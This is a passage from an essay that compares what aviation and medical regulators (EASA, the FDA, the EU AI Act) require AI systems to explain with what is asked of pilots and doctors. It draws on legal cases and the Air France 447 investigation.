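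Doctors pass examinations and then train under supervision. In the UK, the General Medical Council usually renews a doctor's licence every five years, based on yearly appraisals that include feedback from patients and colleagues. Renewal doesn't require anyone to measure how often the doctor's diagnoses are right. Neither pilots nor doctors have to supply a global explanation of their decisions, so a surgeon never has to write down her rule for deciding whom to operate on.

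Aircraft equipment has to meet a safety standard that no pilot could meet. The manufacturer must show that a failure that would destroy the aeroplane has a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Testing alone can't show this. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit on a failure rate at 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, so the tests would have to run for 3 billion hours without such a failure. One aeroplane would need to fly non-stop for about 340,000 years to do that. Manufacturers therefore have to argue from the design, showing what each part does, how it can fail and what would happen if it did. For software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements and test it against them.

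A trial with a few thousand patients can show whether a treatment works, but no feasible trial can show whether an aeroplane part meets the billion-hour standard. This is a stronger reason for wanting design-level explanations than suspicion of machines. However, the argument from design is only as reliable as the manufacturer's assumptions, as the 737 MAX showed.

Neural networks fit this system badly because nobody writes the rule they learn. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how a system that learns from data behaves, and that authorities can't separate a model's behaviour from its data and learning process. So EASA wants evidence about how developers chose and labelled the data, and test results for normal, abnormal and borderline conditions.

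### Aviation's unfinished rules for AI

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an AI application produces its results, according to Fennedy and colleagues. It distinguishes *operational* explainability, for the pilots or controllers who use the system, from *development* explainability, for the engineers who design it and the auditors who check it. EASA's concept paper on AI groups development explainability with post-flight explanations, which investigators may need.

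Air traffic controllers and engineers need different information from the same tool. Fennedy and colleagues give the example of a tool that reports "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" without showing its internal logic. The controller can check the message against the radar and act on it, but the message wouldn't help an engineer find out why the tool had missed another conflict an hour earlier.

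The operational duty resembles one crew member's duty to another. A first officer who recommends an airport should mention the weather, the fuel and anything he hasn't been able to check. Current systems can supply such facts and limits. The development duty has no human counterpart, since examiners don't inspect pilots' brains. Current techniques can meet it only partly for large networks. Its wording also comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, because it concerns how the system actually produces its results.

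In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said a second proposal would link this general framework to existing aviation rules. The specifications were still a proposal in September 2026 and do not yet bind manufacturers.

In June 2026, EASA also released a new version of its concept paper for consultation. Earlier versions covered AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). The new version adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Operational explanations during a flight lose most of their value if nobody is there to read them. Reassurance about such systems would have to come almost entirely from testing and from what the developers can explain beforehand.

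The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and does not require anyone to explain an AI system's decisions. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before approval from AI that keeps learning in service. The second kind is harder to approve because the system may have changed since it was tested. The roadmap also warns against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with people. On that view, an AI system is equipment, so it is not a double standard to ask for its inner workings without asking the same of human experts.

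### How software can avoid FDA review by explaining itself

American law treats much medical software as a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Since 2016, the law has exempted software that advises clinicians if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. If the software meets only the other three, the maker can still sell it but has to follow the rules for devices, which often means first showing the FDA evidence that the software is safe and effective.

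For the fourth criterion, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary of the method, a description of the data and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs. A maker may satisfy the law in another way.

One FDA example is a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guideline it applies, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether any information was missing from the patient's record. A doctor could check every step, and the explanation would be faithful because the program actually applies the guideline.

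A large neural network provides no such match. Its maker could say that it used machine learning, describe the training data and report the error rates, but it is unclear whether this would be enough. The FDA says clearly understanding how the logic was applied to the patient will help the clinician, but it does not say how an opaque model could provide this understanding. It also does not ask for a test of whether the reasons on the screen are the ones the software used, so the criterion mainly requires useful information.

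The FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also notes that people rely more on automated advice when they are in a hurry. It would not exempt a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, or one that guides immediate treatment. The admission score might also be excluded if an emergency department counts as too urgent a setting, even though anyone can check the score's three items in seconds. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical.

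Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so a network that reads chest X-rays remains a device however well its outputs are explained. A program that uses the radiologist's written findings can qualify for the exemption, so the readable pneumonia model would have a better chance.

The FDA revised its guidance twice in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it issued the first revision without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The second revision replaced the first on 29 January, and the FDA still listed the January guidance as final in September. One revision moved the exclusion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington thinks this makes little practical difference, but it clarifies the FDA's reasoning that an explanation offers no protection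 if there is no time to read it.

The current guidance also relaxes a limit on single recommendations. Software that gives one specific answer still formally fails the third criterion, which covers advice that supports the clinician's judgement without replacing it. But where only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that meets the other criteria. Its example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic. A doctor who sees a single answer has less reason to compare alternatives, so it matters more that she reviews the basis for it. The trial with biased models gives some reason to doubt that she would notice a fault in that basis.

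EASA is stricter than the FDA about the tools that aviation organisations use. It says a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The FDA's criterion requires only that the clinician be able to review the basis of the advice, whether or not she does.

The FDA expects software to disclose more than a human adviser has to. A consultant who recommends an antibiotic over the telephone doesn't have to describe the patients she learned from or give her error rate. Her colleague can ask follow-up questions, which partly makes up for this, but he couldn't work out her error rate from the answers.

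### What a patient can ask for

Before treatment, a doctor's main duty is to explain the choice the patient faces. The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, because serious injury was unlikely and the obstetrician thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

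The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the court added that professional standards determine which alternatives are reasonable. A doctor doesn't have to mention an option she has rejected if a responsible body of doctors would support her decision.

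Neither case requires the doctor to explain faithfully how she reached her recommendation. Suppose she favours surgery because her last patient did well after it. If she describes the risks and alternatives correctly, she has probably met her duty even if she never mentions that patient. British doctors must also record their findings and decisions in the notes. A note made at the time is not distorted by hindsight, but it can still give the wrong reason for the decision.

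The EU AI Act goes a little further. Under Article 86, people can ask whoever used certain high-risk AI systems for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. If software had ranked the 72-year-old woman's urgency on arrival at a hospital in the EU, she could ask for an explanation. If a network had only read her X-ray, she would probably have no right to one under Article 86, even though a missed pneumonia might do her more harm. A hospital needs no special technique to say what part the software played. Stating the main elements of a decision that rested on an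 opaque model is harder, because the available tools may identify the wrong ones. The article doesn't mention faithfulness, but a false account could hardly count as an explanation of the decision's main elements.

EU data protection law has an older right against automated decisions. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, points out that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and only if their effects are serious enough. A doctor who considers a network's advice before deciding is usually involved enough to take the case outside this protection. In 2025, in a case about a credit check for a mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people covered by the right can ask for the procedure and principles actually used on their data. This comes closer to requiring faithful explanations than most rules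 in medicine do.

### The AI Act's duties towards hospitals

Most of the AI Act's transparency duties benefit the organisation that uses a system. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions stating the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for particular groups of people and describe any features that help to explain an output. Providers can meet most of these requirements by testing the system, without being able to explain its outputs faithfully.

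Surgeons have to disclose less to their hospitals. A hospital may know a surgeon's results, but she doesn't provide a document describing how accurate her judgement is for older patients or when it tends to fail, though the hospital might well find one useful.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, and override or stop it. A senior doctor has much the same powers over a trainee, but a qualified surgeon usually decides with nobody there to overrule her. Engineers can build in a way to override the software, but the overseer may not notice when to use it. EASA says that merely putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and the record of pilots who monitor each other supports this.

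These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

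The regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a patient could use the right before then.

Some systems may be exempt from the new duties for much longer. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a medical AI product before the relevant date can keep selling the same model as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission may also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to products whose own safety laws offer equal protection. It has until August 2027 to say which products and duties this covers, so medical device makers don't yet know exactly what they will have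 to do.

Most of the Act doesn't apply to aircraft. Articles 13, 14 and 86 don't apply to them directly, though EU lawmakers must take Articles 13 and 14 into account when they write aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. No similar requirement is planned for Article 86. Passengers would therefore have no right under the Act to an explanation of an automated flight system's decisions, and they have no right to an explanation from the captain either.

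The table sets each machine duty against what a human expert owes.

| Duty | Force in October 2026 | What a human expert owes | Can present techniques meet it? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA: explain to pilots and controllers | Proposed | About the same, to colleagues | Largely, with facts that users can check | Useful, reliable information |
| EASA: explain to developers and auditors | Proposed | Less | Yes for conventional software, partly for large networks | Something close to a faithful explanation |
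| FDA: let the clinician review the basis | A condition for exemption | Less about data and error rates | Yes for software that applies guidelines, doubtful for large networks | Useful information |
| AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Less | Largely, by testing | Useful information |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | About the same for trainees, less for qualified experts | Yes for overriding, doubtful for noticing errors | Useful information |
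| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally applies, but probably unusable before December 2027 | About the same | Yes for the system's role, doubtful for an opaque model's reasons | Useful information that presumably has to be true |

Where regulators require more of machines than of people, they mostly require evidence about performance, such as error rates and test data. Hospitals could collect much of this evidence for doctors too, so one could argue that we should require more of people. EASA's development requirement is the exception, because no doctor or pilot could meet it.

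### Air France 447

After an accident, investigators ask much more about a pilot's decisions than passengers or controllers do. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, so investigators can check pilots' accounts, or partly reconstruct events if the pilots have died.

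Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Searchers retrieved the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later. The BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, used their data in its final report in 2012.

The recorders precisely recorded what the aeroplane and its controls did. While the captain was resting, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took control and pulled the nose up. The aeroplane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the co-pilot kept making mostly nose-up inputs. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aeroplane hit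 the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. The recorders show that the co-pilot at the controls did the opposite for most of the descent, but not why. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, so nobody can tell whether they failed to hear it, thought it was false or didn't understand it. About two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot at the controls said he had the impression they were going very fast. If he believed that, raising the nose would have made sense to him. But the aeroplane had already stalled by then, so the remark may not explain why he first pulled up.

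The BEA considered several other explanations, including that the sudden loss of the autopilot might have startled him, or that he might have been following the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot which way to steer. The investigators worked out that the bars had probably indicated nose-up at times. They couldn't confirm what he saw because the data recorder stored neither the bars' position nor the speed displayed on his side of the cockpit. The BEA recommended recording both and filming the instrument panel. A film would show what the instruments displayed, but not whether he looked at them or believed them.

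The BEA could recommend improvements without settling why the pilot acted as he did. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable speed readings there. Better training would help whether a pilot had mistaken a stall for excessive speed or had simply been startled. A prosecutor or a bereaved family might still want to know which it was, but the recordings can't show it. The investigators of flight 1549 could at least ask the captain about his reasons.

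In England, hospitals must tell a patient about a serious safety incident, apologise and explain what they know. If the patient sues, the court mainly asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the treatment, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. This tests whether the treatment can be justified, so a doctor who chose a proper treatment for a foolish reason would normally pass.

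The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Patients often have years to bring a claim, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period might no longer have them when a patient sues. The EU has also given its AI Office the power to order companies it supervises to explain their systems and keep relevant data. A company's explanation might not match how its system actually works, but investigators could test it if they had the exact model and its inputs. If a neural network had been flying Air France 447 in the co-pilot's place, they could rerun the last four minutes with correct speed readings and see whether it still pulled up. An event log alone might not contain enough data for this test.
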